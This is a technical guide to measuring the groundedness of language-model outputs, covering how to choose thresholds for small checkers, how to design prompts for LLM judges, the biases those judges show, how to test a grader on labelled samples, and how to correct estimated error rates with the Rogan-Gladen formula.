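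The threshold can also distort comparisons between checkers. Removing the artificial examples from MiniCheck's training lowered its balanced accuracy by 14.8 points at a threshold of 0.5, but by only 6.0 points when each dataset had its own threshold. More than half of the examples' apparent benefit at 0.5 came from scores that were better suited to that threshold.

Changing the threshold won't make a checker accurate if it ranks claims badly. Trautmann and colleagues chose a threshold for FactKB, another small checker, using legal answers like those in the test, and its accuracy was still only 51.0%. Two versions of HHEM reached 59.5% and 56.3%, a checker trained on 558 examples from the same legal data reached 62.0%, and GPT-4o reached 76.3%. These answers were unusually hard to check because GPT-4o had been told to make its changes subtle, but subtle changes can matter a great deal in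 law.

The right threshold also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are ungrounded, and a checker performs as Lynx did on average:

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 × 0.829 ≈ 41 | 950 × 0.173 ≈ 164 | 20% |
| Strict (1% false alarms) | 50 × 0.354 ≈ 18 | 950 × 0.01 ≈ 10 | About 65% |

A hospital with staff to review 205 flagged notes might prefer the default. A chatbot that withholds every flagged answer would probably need the strict setting, even though that setting misses most of the errors. Either way, the evaluator should set the threshold on labelled examples from their own documents and test it on different ones. Setting a strict threshold requires many supported examples, because 1% of 300 is only three.

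### When a small checker is the right choice

The clearest reason to use a trained checker is a high volume of checks. Si and colleagues report that 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. At those rates, a million checks would cost about $83 and $12,750, respectively. For a single test of 1,200 claims, the saving is about $15, which is hardly worth a loss of accuracy.

Small checkers can be slower than GPT-4o. On the legal answers, GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 and 4.6 for the two versions of HHEM and 32.8 for Lynx. This may be partly because Trautmann and colleagues had the small checkers compare each sentence of the response with each sentence of the context. A five-sentence response and a 200-sentence context make 1,000 pairs to check. Using larger chunks, or first searching for the relevant parts of the context, would reduce the delay.

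A hospital or law firm that is not allowed to send its documents to another company may choose a trained checker for privacy alone. HHEM-2.1-Open, for example, needs less than 600 megabytes of memory, so it can run on a computer the organisation already owns.

Repeatability matters most to a team that tracks its scores over months. The team can keep a copy of an open checker and use it on every version of its product, while the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. A checker that outputs only a score should also give the same result each time for the same text, but one that generates written reasoning may not unless the team turns off random sampling.

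## Language models as judges

An evaluator tells an LLM judge what counts as support in a prompt and can change that rule in minutes, whereas a trained checker learns it from thousands of examples. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that LLM judges commonly agree with people better than other metrics do. Their lead can be small, however, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. On four sets of human-labelled summaries, the best judge without special help, GPT-4o, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 73.5% for the best trained checker, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

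### Judge designs and their cost in calls

The simplest judge reads the context and the response and gives one verdict on the whole response. The groundedness judge in Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* works this way and needs no reference answer. Other judges give a verdict and a quotation for each sentence, or extract the claims and judge each one. An evaluator can also give the same task to several judges and combine their verdicts.

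For the four sentences and eight claims of the trial summary, the number of calls would be:

| Design | One item per call | All items in one call |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 1 | 1 |
| A verdict and a quotation for each sentence | 4 | 1 |
| Claim extraction, then a verdict for each claim | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The same, with three judges voting on each claim | 1 + 3 × 8 = 25 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

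Most of the cost comes from the context, which every verdict call has to include. With a context of 10,000 words, judging eight claims separately requires sending 80,000 words of context, while judging them all in a single call requires 10,000. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) contains a prompt that extracts the claims, labels them and quotes the evidence in a single call. The drawback is that each judge then makes its own list of claims.

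More model calls don't always improve accuracy. Tamber and colleagues tested two prompts for judging the whole summary, one from the FACTS Grounding benchmark and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a Ragas prompt for judging a list of claims. The figures are average balanced accuracies on the four datasets.

| Judge | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt | Claim by claim |
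|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 75.0% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.4% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 58.2% | 67.8% |

Splitting helped the smallest Llama by nine points and slightly hurt the strongest models. It may have hurt them because false alarms add up when a single failed claim fails the whole summary. But the designs also used different prompts, and switching between the two whole-summary prompts affected Qwen2.5 72B more than splitting did. All these models are out of date, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison with the judge they plan to use.

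Combining judges by majority vote helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. On FaithBench, three judges with balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% reached 80.7% by majority vote. Independent mistakes would have given about 86%, so the judges evidently tend to fail on the same summaries. Adding o3-mini to the vote gave 80.2%, which is lower than the 84.0% o3-mini scored alone. In a second test with a different set of three judges, the vote beat the best single judge on three of four datasets, by at most about three points. Averaging the verdicts instead of voting preserves disagreement, so a person may want to review a claim that scores 2/3.

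### A judge prompt for the trial summary

This prompt asks for claims, quotations and labels in one call:

```
Check whether the report supports each claim in the response.

1. Use only the report. Treat it as correct, even if you believe
   it is wrong.
2. Read each sentence to its end. List every claim in it,
   including places, dates and reasons.
3. For each claim, copy the words of the report that bear on it
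   most closely. If there are none, write "none".
4. Then give the claim one label:
   SUPPORTED: the report alone shows that it is true. Accept
     paraphrase and arithmetic, but not likely guesses.
   CONTRADICTED: the report shows that it is false.
   OUTSIDE: it follows only with a fact that the report lacks.
     Name the fact.
   INVENTED: none of the above.
5. Never label a claim SUPPORTED if it is stronger, broader or
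   more certain than the report.
6. Use the rest of the response only to work out what words such
   as "it" refer to, never as evidence.
7. Do not calculate a score.

Report: [the trial report]
Response: [the four sentences]
```

A correct judge would return:

| Claim | Words from the report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults | "enrolled 412 adults" | SUPPORTED |
| The trial took place in Lyon | "three hospitals in Lyon" | SUPPORTED |
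| The median stay was two days shorter with the drug | "6 days with the drug and 8 with placebo" | SUPPORTED |
| The trial ran at three hospitals | "ran at three hospitals" | SUPPORTED |
| The trial ran in France | "in Lyon" | OUTSIDE (Lyon is in France) |
| The trial ended in July 2025 | "from March to June 2025" | CONTRADICTED |
| Eleven patients withdrew | "Eleven patients withdrew" | SUPPORTED |
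| They withdrew because of side effects | none | INVENTED |

Each instruction is there to prevent a particular error:

- **Instruction 1** stops the judge from correcting the report from memory.
- **Instruction 2** is for endings such as "because of side effects", which a judge can miss once the first half of the sentence has checked out.
- **Instruction 3** puts the quotation before the label. A model writes its output in order, so a quotation that comes first can influence the label, while one that comes afterwards may only justify it. A program can also search the report for each quotation and reject any that isn't there.
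- **Instruction 4** leaves out "partially supported", so the judge has to decide which part of a sentence fails.
- **Instruction 5** catches overstatements such as "The drug shortens hospital stays".
- **Instruction 6** stops a detail invented in one sentence from supporting the same detail in another. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave their judges a similar rule.
- **Instruction 7** leaves the arithmetic to a program, which counts five supported claims out of eight. The prompt in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* has the judge do the counting, which adds a source of error for no benefit.

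### Rubrics and labelled examples

In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) added four things to a judge, one after another, and measured its agreement with people after each addition. The benchmark gives a model a clip of music, speech or other sound, along with a question that encourages it to invent something. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, works from a text description instead of the audio, so its task is close to checking an answer against a document.

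1. **A rubric for each question**, in the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …", gave the largest gain.
2. **Six examples labelled by people**, three grounded and three hallucinated, gave a further gain.
3. **Web search**, for questions that depend on outside facts, changed almost nothing.
4. **A refined prompt**, which Soi and colleagues revised after studying the judge's disagreements with people, gave another clear gain.

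The finished judge agreed with people on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.797. People agreed with each other on about 94%, with a kappa of about 0.88.

The rubric helps because it specifies what the context does not support. If a user asked why the eleven patients withdrew, the rubric might read "Hallucinated if the response gives a reason. Grounded if it says that the report gives none, or declines to answer." Without "or declines to answer", the judge could fail a response that invents nothing. Soi and colleagues describe a question about violin technique paired with a solo piano clip. A rubric that accepts only an explicit correction would fail the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip".

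The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The annotators could see the rubric while labelling, so some of the gain may come from people and judge reading the same instructions. Soi and colleagues also seem to have tuned the rubrics and prompt on the same human labels that they used to measure agreement. They added the rubric before the human examples, so the examples might have helped more without it. Rubrics suit a fixed set of test questions, but for a live chatbot, another model would have to write a new one for every question.

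### FaithJudge: errors that people marked in other responses

Tamber and colleagues give their judge, FaithJudge, other summaries of the same article as examples, in which people have marked the unsupported words and the relevant part of the source. For the trial report, the examples might include an older summary with "due to adverse reactions" marked as unsupported. The judge would then have a good chance of catching "because of side effects" in a new summary.

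FaithBench has ten labelled summaries for each article, so Tamber and colleagues could show a judge nine of them and test it on the tenth. They used only summaries with clear labels (Unwanted or consistent). The middle column gives each judge's balanced accuracy with the best of the three ordinary prompts.

| Judge | Without marked summaries | With marked summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
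| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

These are large gains on a dataset where ordinary judges do badly, although the examples did not help the smallest Llama. With more examples, the judge caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms. On RAGTruth responses, o3-mini gained between 4 and 10 points.

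With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge passed 74 of the 396 summaries labeled Unwanted and 50 of the 84 labeled Benign, which contain acceptable additions from outside the source. An evaluator who counts every outside addition as unsupported should expect balanced accuracy below 84%. When Benign and Questionable summaries counted as failures, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS prompt.

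The main limitation is that people must first label several responses to the same source. That is reasonable for a benchmark that gives each new model the same articles, but impossible for most live traffic. The examples may also become less useful over time, because newer models may make kinds of errors that don't appear in the labelled summaries.

The results also suggest that reasoning models make good use of examples. Without examples, o3-mini's best average on the four datasets was slightly below GPT-4o's, but with them it did much better on FaithBench. The two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Work on judges that rely on their own knowledge offers a fairer comparison.

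### Using the judge's own knowledge

A judge model with broad knowledge can check a response against that knowledge instead of the context. Researchers can test for this with contexts that state falsehoods. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,900 problems of three kinds, in which the contexts lack the answer, conflict with each other, or contradict common knowledge. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a text stating that wood is magnetic. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models given false contexts often fell back on common knowledge, and Ming and colleagues found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the context.

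FaithEval tests models that answer questions, but its idea is easy to adapt for testing judges. Suppose the trial report placed Lyon in Germany. A judge should then pass the claim "The trial ran in Germany" and fail "The trial ran in France". *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes prompts for generating such material on a larger scale by having a model write realistic false evidence against a true claim or for a false one.

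Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested judges directly, though with short reference answers instead of documents. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. Lee and colleagues then swapped the reference for a false one. The task stayed the same, and half of the responses matched, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results on science questions when the false answer was a random one of the same type:

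| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common mistake was rejecting a response that matched the false reference. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly fell, which is good evidence that the judges could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference. GPT-4o also lost between 8 and 22 points when the false answers were plausible, so the problem isn't limited to absurd random swaps, which a judge could reasonably treat as typing errors.

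Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's losses on random swaps by only about a third. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its losses on plausible swaps but raised its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The version of Qwen3 with built-in reasoning did much better than the one without, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Using a newer reasoning model therefore seems to help more than making the instructions firmer.

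When judging groundedness, a model probably makes the opposite mistake more often, passing a true claim that the context doesn't support. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured something very close to this. A model labelled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cited the sentences it had relied on. Deng and colleagues deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this four times. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information".

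On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Some of this remaining accuracy is legitimate, because another sentence in the article may support the same claim. But models also cited irrelevant sentences and sentences that didn't exist, and a program that checks quotations would catch only the nonexistent ones. On claims from scientific papers, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to know already, it kept 1% of its original accuracy after four deletions.

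Training can nearly remove the problem. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it, and the model then kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion. Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse, and the model kept 89%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary training data contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so the model never saw how to respond when evidence was missing. An evaluator who can't train the judge can still test it by deleting evidence. If the judge still marks "Eleven patients withdrew" as supported after that sentence is deleted from the report, it isn't basing its verdict on the report.

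### Partial support and the ends of sentences

A judge that has a middle label may use it for sentences that people would label unsupported, as GPT-4o often did at TREC 2024. This can inflate a score. The prompt in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* has an "ambiguous" label for claims that are unclear or only partly supported, and the published faithfulness score counts those claims as fully supported. If a judge took each sentence of the trial summary as one claim and labelled sentence 4 ambiguous, the score would be 3/4 instead of 2/4.

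The remedy is to split the sentence and drop the partial-support label or, if the data is already labeled, to count partial support as a failure.

Splitting also helps with errors at the end of a sentence. These are hard to count, but the audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello includes an example. A video on a genetic disorder explained that nail changes become less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers. The claim began correctly but ended by saying that the changes become less *severe*. Grok 4.1 Fast passed it, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did not. Long claims have more room for such errors. Across the audit's statistical models, ten extra words multiplied the odds that a judge would reject a claim by between 1.3 and 2.3.

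An evaluator can measure how much an error's position affects the judge by putting the same error in different parts of a sentence. For example, "Because of side effects, eleven patients withdrew" and "Eleven patients withdrew because of side effects" should both fail. If the judge catches the first much more often, it should check individual claims instead of whole sentences.

### Favouring its own model family

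Judges may rate responses from their own model family more favorably, perhaps because the wording is familiar. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and each other's responses using the FaithJudge prompt. The table shows how many of each model's 511 responses each judge marked as hallucinated.

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
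|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

No judge rated itself best. Gemini found fewer errors in its own responses than the other judges did (first column), but it was lenient with all three models and rated o3-mini slightly better than itself. Llama found a smaller gap between itself and the other models than the other judges did. This could be favouritism, or Llama could have raised more false alarms on all three models, which would also make the gap look smaller.

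The audit doesn't show clear favouritism either. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 3.8% to 6.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims, depending on the subject. Grok, from a different company, rejected 3.7% to 6.5%.

These tests are small, and the human-marked examples may have kept the FaithJudge judges from favoring their own families. The safe choice is a judge from a family that isn't being compared. If every major family is in the comparison, a panel like the one for FACTS Grounding reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A judge that scores its own family nine points too high still raises that family's average on a three-judge panel by three points.

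### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

The same judge can give quite different results with two sensible prompts. On summaries of council meetings, Qwen2.5 72B had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% with the FACTS prompt and 83.4% with the step-by-step one. Which prompt works better may also depend on the judge. On FaithBench, Llama 3.3 70B did nearly eight points better with the FACTS prompt.

Soi and colleagues found less variation. Agreement with people ranged from 87.3% to 90.1% across three wordings of the judge prompt, and from 86.4% to 90.1% across three versions of the rubrics. They conclude that their judge isn't overly sensitive to wording. That seems fair, and a detailed rubric may be part of the reason, since it leaves less for the rest of the prompt to specify. Still, a three-point difference is enough to reverse a close comparison between two systems.

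The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of labelled examples, test it on another, and then keep it fixed. If the judge model changes, the prompt should be chosen and tested again. Averaging the verdicts from two prompts, as one of the Ragas metrics does, makes the result depend less on either wording but doubles the number of judge calls.

### Missing evidence in long contexts

A judge that reads a long context in one pass can overlook the relevant passage. Nam and colleagues' browser-agent judge did much better when it wrote down the evidence first. The instruction to quote before labelling applies the same idea to text. Searching the context for each claim also helps.

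An evaluator can test a judge by placing the trial report near the beginning, then the middle, then the end of a long file of other reports, and asking about the same eight claims each time. If the judge's labels change with the report's position, the context is too long for that judge.

Sometimes the judge never receives the evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had their judges read transcripts and descriptions of videos, but a claim might rest on a chart that appears only on screen. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself for 997 claims, about half of which it had originally rejected, it accepted 62.6%, a net change of about 125 claims. Some of this change may not be due to the visuals. Rejected claims were rare in the full audit, so a sample that is half rejections will contain many borderline ones, and some of those would probably have passed on a second reading of the same transcript.

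### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with the same prompt can draw the line in different places. In the video audit, GPT-5.2's strictness about overstatement accounts for most of its extra rejections, as the figures for general-knowledge questions show:

| Judge | Rejected | Share of rejections labelled "overstated" | Rejected for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 60.3% | 7.4% |
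| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.6% |

Excluding claims labeled "overstated" shrinks a gap of about 12 points to less than two. But the labels aren't entirely reliable. One claim contradicted the video by putting a subtype of autism at 14% of cases instead of 19%, yet GPT-5.2 labeled it overstated and Grok labeled it unverifiable. Excluding "overstated" claims can therefore also exclude other kinds of error.

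Human labels don't establish how strict a judge should be. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of claims and with the other, who labeled a different sample, on 82.4%. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose both samples so that Gemini had rejected about half of the claims, so the samples contain relatively few of the disputed claims that only GPT-5.2 rejected.

Publishing the rejection rate with and without overstated claims lets readers apply their own standard. Labelled borderline examples should also make judges agree more with one another, as they made Soi and colleagues' judge agree more with people. Comparisons between systems vary less from judge to judge than the rates themselves do. In Tamber and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination rate was 6.1% with one judge and 13.9% with another, but all three judges found the most errors in Llama 4 Maverick's responses.

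## Testing a grader and correcting its errors

A grader can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran a commercial checker they call Reader A on eleven public datasets. It caught 84% of the unsupported claims in one dataset and 37% in another. An evaluator can't know in advance how well a grader will do on their own documents, so they need to test it on labelled responses from the system it will grade.

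### Building a test set from one's own responses

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise trial reports. A grader has checked 3,000 claims from the summaries and flagged 300 as unsupported. If staff label a random 300 of the 3,000 claims, they might find only 20 unsupported ones. If the grader flagged 16 of those 20, its measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

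Sampling the flagged and passed claims separately turns up more errors for the same effort. Say staff label 150 of the 300 flagged claims and find 80 unsupported, then label 300 of the 2,700 passed claims and find 4 unsupported. Scaled up, that makes 160 unsupported claims among the flagged and 36 among the passed, so the grader catches about 160/196 = 82% of them. This estimate depends heavily on the four errors found among the passed claims. If staff had found eight, it would be 160/232 = 69%. Labelling only the flagged claims would take less work, but staff couldn't then estimate how many unsupported claims the grader misses.

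Staff should label claims without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should use half of the labelled claims to choose the grader's prompt and threshold, and the other half to test the grader, keeping all claims about the same report in the same half.

The system that Hobbs and Hinson sell, also called GauntletScore, combines answers from three models. Its balanced accuracy was 80.07% on the claims they had used to set its rules and 79.26% on new claims. The drop is small, probably because they had thousands of claims. A prompt chosen on 50 claims could lose much more accuracy. They also finalized the system and the rules for stopping early before running the final test, so they couldn't keep adjusting the system to improve its score.

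The test should cover the whole process, including claim extraction and the search for evidence, so staff should start from complete responses and list any claims the extraction step missed.

Running a grader repeatedly on the same items tests only its consistency, because any grader can repeat the same mistake. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models rate the quality of 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.275. Llama 3 8B is an old model, and it wasn't judging groundedness in this study.

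### What the public test sets contain

Public test sets are useful for choosing which graders to try. LLM-AggreFact, the largest one described here, combines eleven datasets of human-labelled claims, each with the text to check it against. Its test portion has 29,320 claims. These five datasets show how much the mix of labels and Reader A's performance vary:

| Dataset | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught |
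|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 15,102 | 1,269 | 7.3% | 78.9% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 2,971 | 731 | 29.9% | 51.3% |
| REVEAL (steps in chains of reasoning) | 400 | 1,310 | 4.8% | 80.8% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 501 | 57 | 2.6% | 36.8% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 111 | 247 | 11.7% | 83.4% |

The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy on each of eleven datasets and averages the results with equal weight. RAGTruth supplies more than half of the claims but only one eleventh of the score, while the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN determine half of that dataset's score, or one twenty-second of the total. GauntletScore caught 33 of those 57 and Reader A caught 21. That difference of twelve claims alone changes the final average by almost a full point, about the same as the gap between the first and fifth systems on the published leaderboard.

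RAGTruth is the closest match for everyday traffic because its requests are fairly ordinary, although the models that wrote its responses are out of date. FaithBench's deliberately difficult summaries and VeriGray's newer summaries of the same documents are good for exposing a grader's weaknesses, but a low score on them doesn't mean the grader will do equally badly on ordinary summaries.

All these labels are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they can't rule this out for any system on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The hospital's own labels don't have this problem as long as it keeps them private.

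### Grader results from 2024 to 2026

Results on different test sets aren't directly comparable, but the dates help to show which ones are out of date.

| Published | Test set | Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LLM-AggreFact, ten datasets | GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| 2025 | FaithBench, clear labels only | o3-mini, best ordinary prompt | 68.8% |
| 2025 | FaithBench, clear labels only | o3-mini, shown marked summaries | 84.0% |
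| 2025 | VeriGray | MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% |
| 2025 | VeriGray | GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| 2025 | VeriGray | GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% |
| November 2026 | LLM-AggreFact, eleven datasets | nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| November 2026 | LLM-AggreFact, eleven datasets | GauntletScore | 79.5% |

A grader can score well on balanced accuracy and still miss many errors. Ding and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on VeriGray but caught only 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, and that 69.8% of its flags were right. MiniCheck 7B caught only 25.7%. DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same balanced accuracy as MiniCheck, at 60.4%, and caught even fewer errors (21.3%), but 90.1% of its flags were right, compared with 55.4% of MiniCheck's. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore waste much less of a reviewer's time, though neither it nor MiniCheck would be safe as the only check.

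These figures leave out the sentences labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. The LLM judges usually mistook Out-Dependent sentences for supported ones, so an evaluator who counts outside knowledge as unsupported should expect them to miss more unsupported sentences. GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the human labels prompted Ding and colleagues to review those labels.

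Nobody seems to have published VeriGray scores for the leading models of 2026. The dataset is public, and testing a new judge on the roughly 1,800 sentences with clear labels would cost about $23 at the rate Si and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2.

On LLM-AggreFact, newer graders have made only modest gains. Decision models, which answer a question with a probability instead of written text, lead the November 2026 leaderboard. The top model, nimble-v4-max, scores about four points above GPT-4's result from 2024, although the added dataset makes this comparison rough. Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, about the same as the leaders.

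Faulty labels may be part of the reason. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect grader scores only 90%. On ExpertQA, the six leading published systems all score between 59.0% and 60.6%, which suggests a problem with the task or its labels as well as with the graders. Small differences between systems' scores are also unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the averages of most systems near the top.

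### Ranking systems, estimating an error rate and flagging claims

A grader can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. A team choosing between systems needs a grader that ranks them correctly, even if every score is too high. A team publishing an error rate needs the overall rate to be accurate, and a team deciding which claims to withhold or review needs each claim to be labeled correctly.

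A judge's average can be right even when it misjudges individual claims. In the trial summary, suppose a judge marks the invented "because of side effects" as supported and marks the trial's main result, that the median stay was two days shorter, as unsupported. The two errors cancel, so the judge still reports the correct total of five supported claims out of eight.

In the university chatbot study by Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4's average score for groundedness almost matched people's (1.667 against 1.632), although kappa was only 0.40. The judge scored 11 of the 39 answers wrongly. If six of those scores were one point too high and five were one point too low, they would shift the average by only 1/39, or about 0.03. The judge's average is a reasonable estimate for this chatbot, but a student relying on the judge's verdict about a single answer would often be misled.

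At TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgements of whether citations supported an answer's sentences with those of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used more than 50 submissions on 17 topics. Averaged over all the topics, the two sets of scores ranked the submissions similarly. They agreed much less closely on single topics, so an automatic score was less reliable for one answer than for a whole system.

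Even a good overall ranking can contain large errors. These are the weighted precision scores of four submissions, two with small gaps between the human and automatic scores and two with large ones:

| Submission | Human score | Automatic score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
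| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 | +0.31 |

The last submission ranked 21st with human judges and 6th with the automatic judge. A team could use the automatic scores to narrow 50 systems down to ten, but it should have people judge those ten before picking a winner.

The grader with the higher balanced accuracy can be the worse choice for flagging unsupported claims. On RAGTruth, Reader A's balanced accuracy was 85.8% and GauntletScore's was 87.8%. Reader A correctly flagged about 1,000 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 1,100 supported ones, so 48% of its flags were right. GauntletScore correctly flagged about 150 more unsupported claims but wrongly flagged about 2,280 supported ones, so only 34% of its flags were right. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, while RAGTruth has twelve times as many supported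 claims.

A grader's confident passes can also be useful because they let reviewers concentrate on the remaining sentences. Ding and colleagues had judges separate sentences that the document supports explicitly from those it supports only implicitly. GPT-5 with web pages could set aside over 60% of the sentences as safe, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

### Correcting an estimated error rate

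Suppose the hospital's grader catches 80% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and flags 10% of all claims. The share of claims that are unsupported isn't 10%, because some flags are false alarms and some unsupported claims go unflagged.

Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, c the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and p the share flagged. The flagged claims are the unsupported claims that the grader catches plus the supported claims that it wrongly flags:

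p = c × u + f × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives:

u = (p − f) / (c − f) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 6.7%

With the hospital's 3,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Supported** | 140 | 2,660 | 2,800 |
| **Total** | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

Only 160 of the 300 flags (53%) are right. The hospital can report a corrected error rate of 6.7%, but the correction doesn't identify the false flags or the 40 errors the grader missed.

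This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the grader must be better than random guessing, meaning that c must be larger than f. If c and f are equal, the grader flags the same share of claims no matter how many are unsupported, and the formula divides by zero.

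The result can also be negative. If the grader flagged only 4% of the claims, the formula would give (0.04 − 0.05)/0.75 ≈ −1.3%. That could be due to chance in a small sample, but it may mean that the false alarm rate is lower on these claims than in the test. The evaluator should check the grader against a fresh set of labels before reporting an error rate of zero.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

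The hospital has only estimates of c and f, and an error of two percentage points in the false alarm rate changes the answer considerably. If the false alarm rate is really 3%, the true error rate is (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 9.1%. If it is 7%, the true error rate is about 4.1%.

Suppose the two rates come from a test on 100 unsupported and 200 supported claims. Treating the claims as independent, the usual approximation for the standard error of u is:

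SE(u) ≈ √[SE(p)² + (1 − u)² × SE(f)² + u² × SE(c)²] / (c − f)

Here SE(p) is about 0.5 points, SE(f) 1.5 points and SE(c) 4 points. The catch rate is the least certain of the three, but its error contributes little because the formula multiplies it by u, which is small. The standard error of u is about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2.6% to 10.7%.

The formula also shows where more work would help:

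| Change | 95% margin around 6.7% |
|---|---|
| None | ±4.1 points |
| Grade 30,000 claims instead of 3,000 | ±3.8 points |
| Label 800 more unsupported claims | ±4.0 points |
| Label 800 more supported claims | ±2.3 points |

Labelling more supported claims helps most because nearly all the claims are supported, so a small error in the estimated false alarm rate affects many of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a method for dividing labels between supported and unsupported claims to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

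Claims from the same response aren't independent, but a bootstrap can account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap after GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly classified 3 of the other 94 as similar.

The procedure translates easily to groundedness:

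1. Draw a new set of responses at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculate the share of claims flagged. Drawing whole responses keeps related claims together.
2. Draw new values for the catch rate and the false alarm rate, allowing for the size of the labelled test.
3. Apply the correction.
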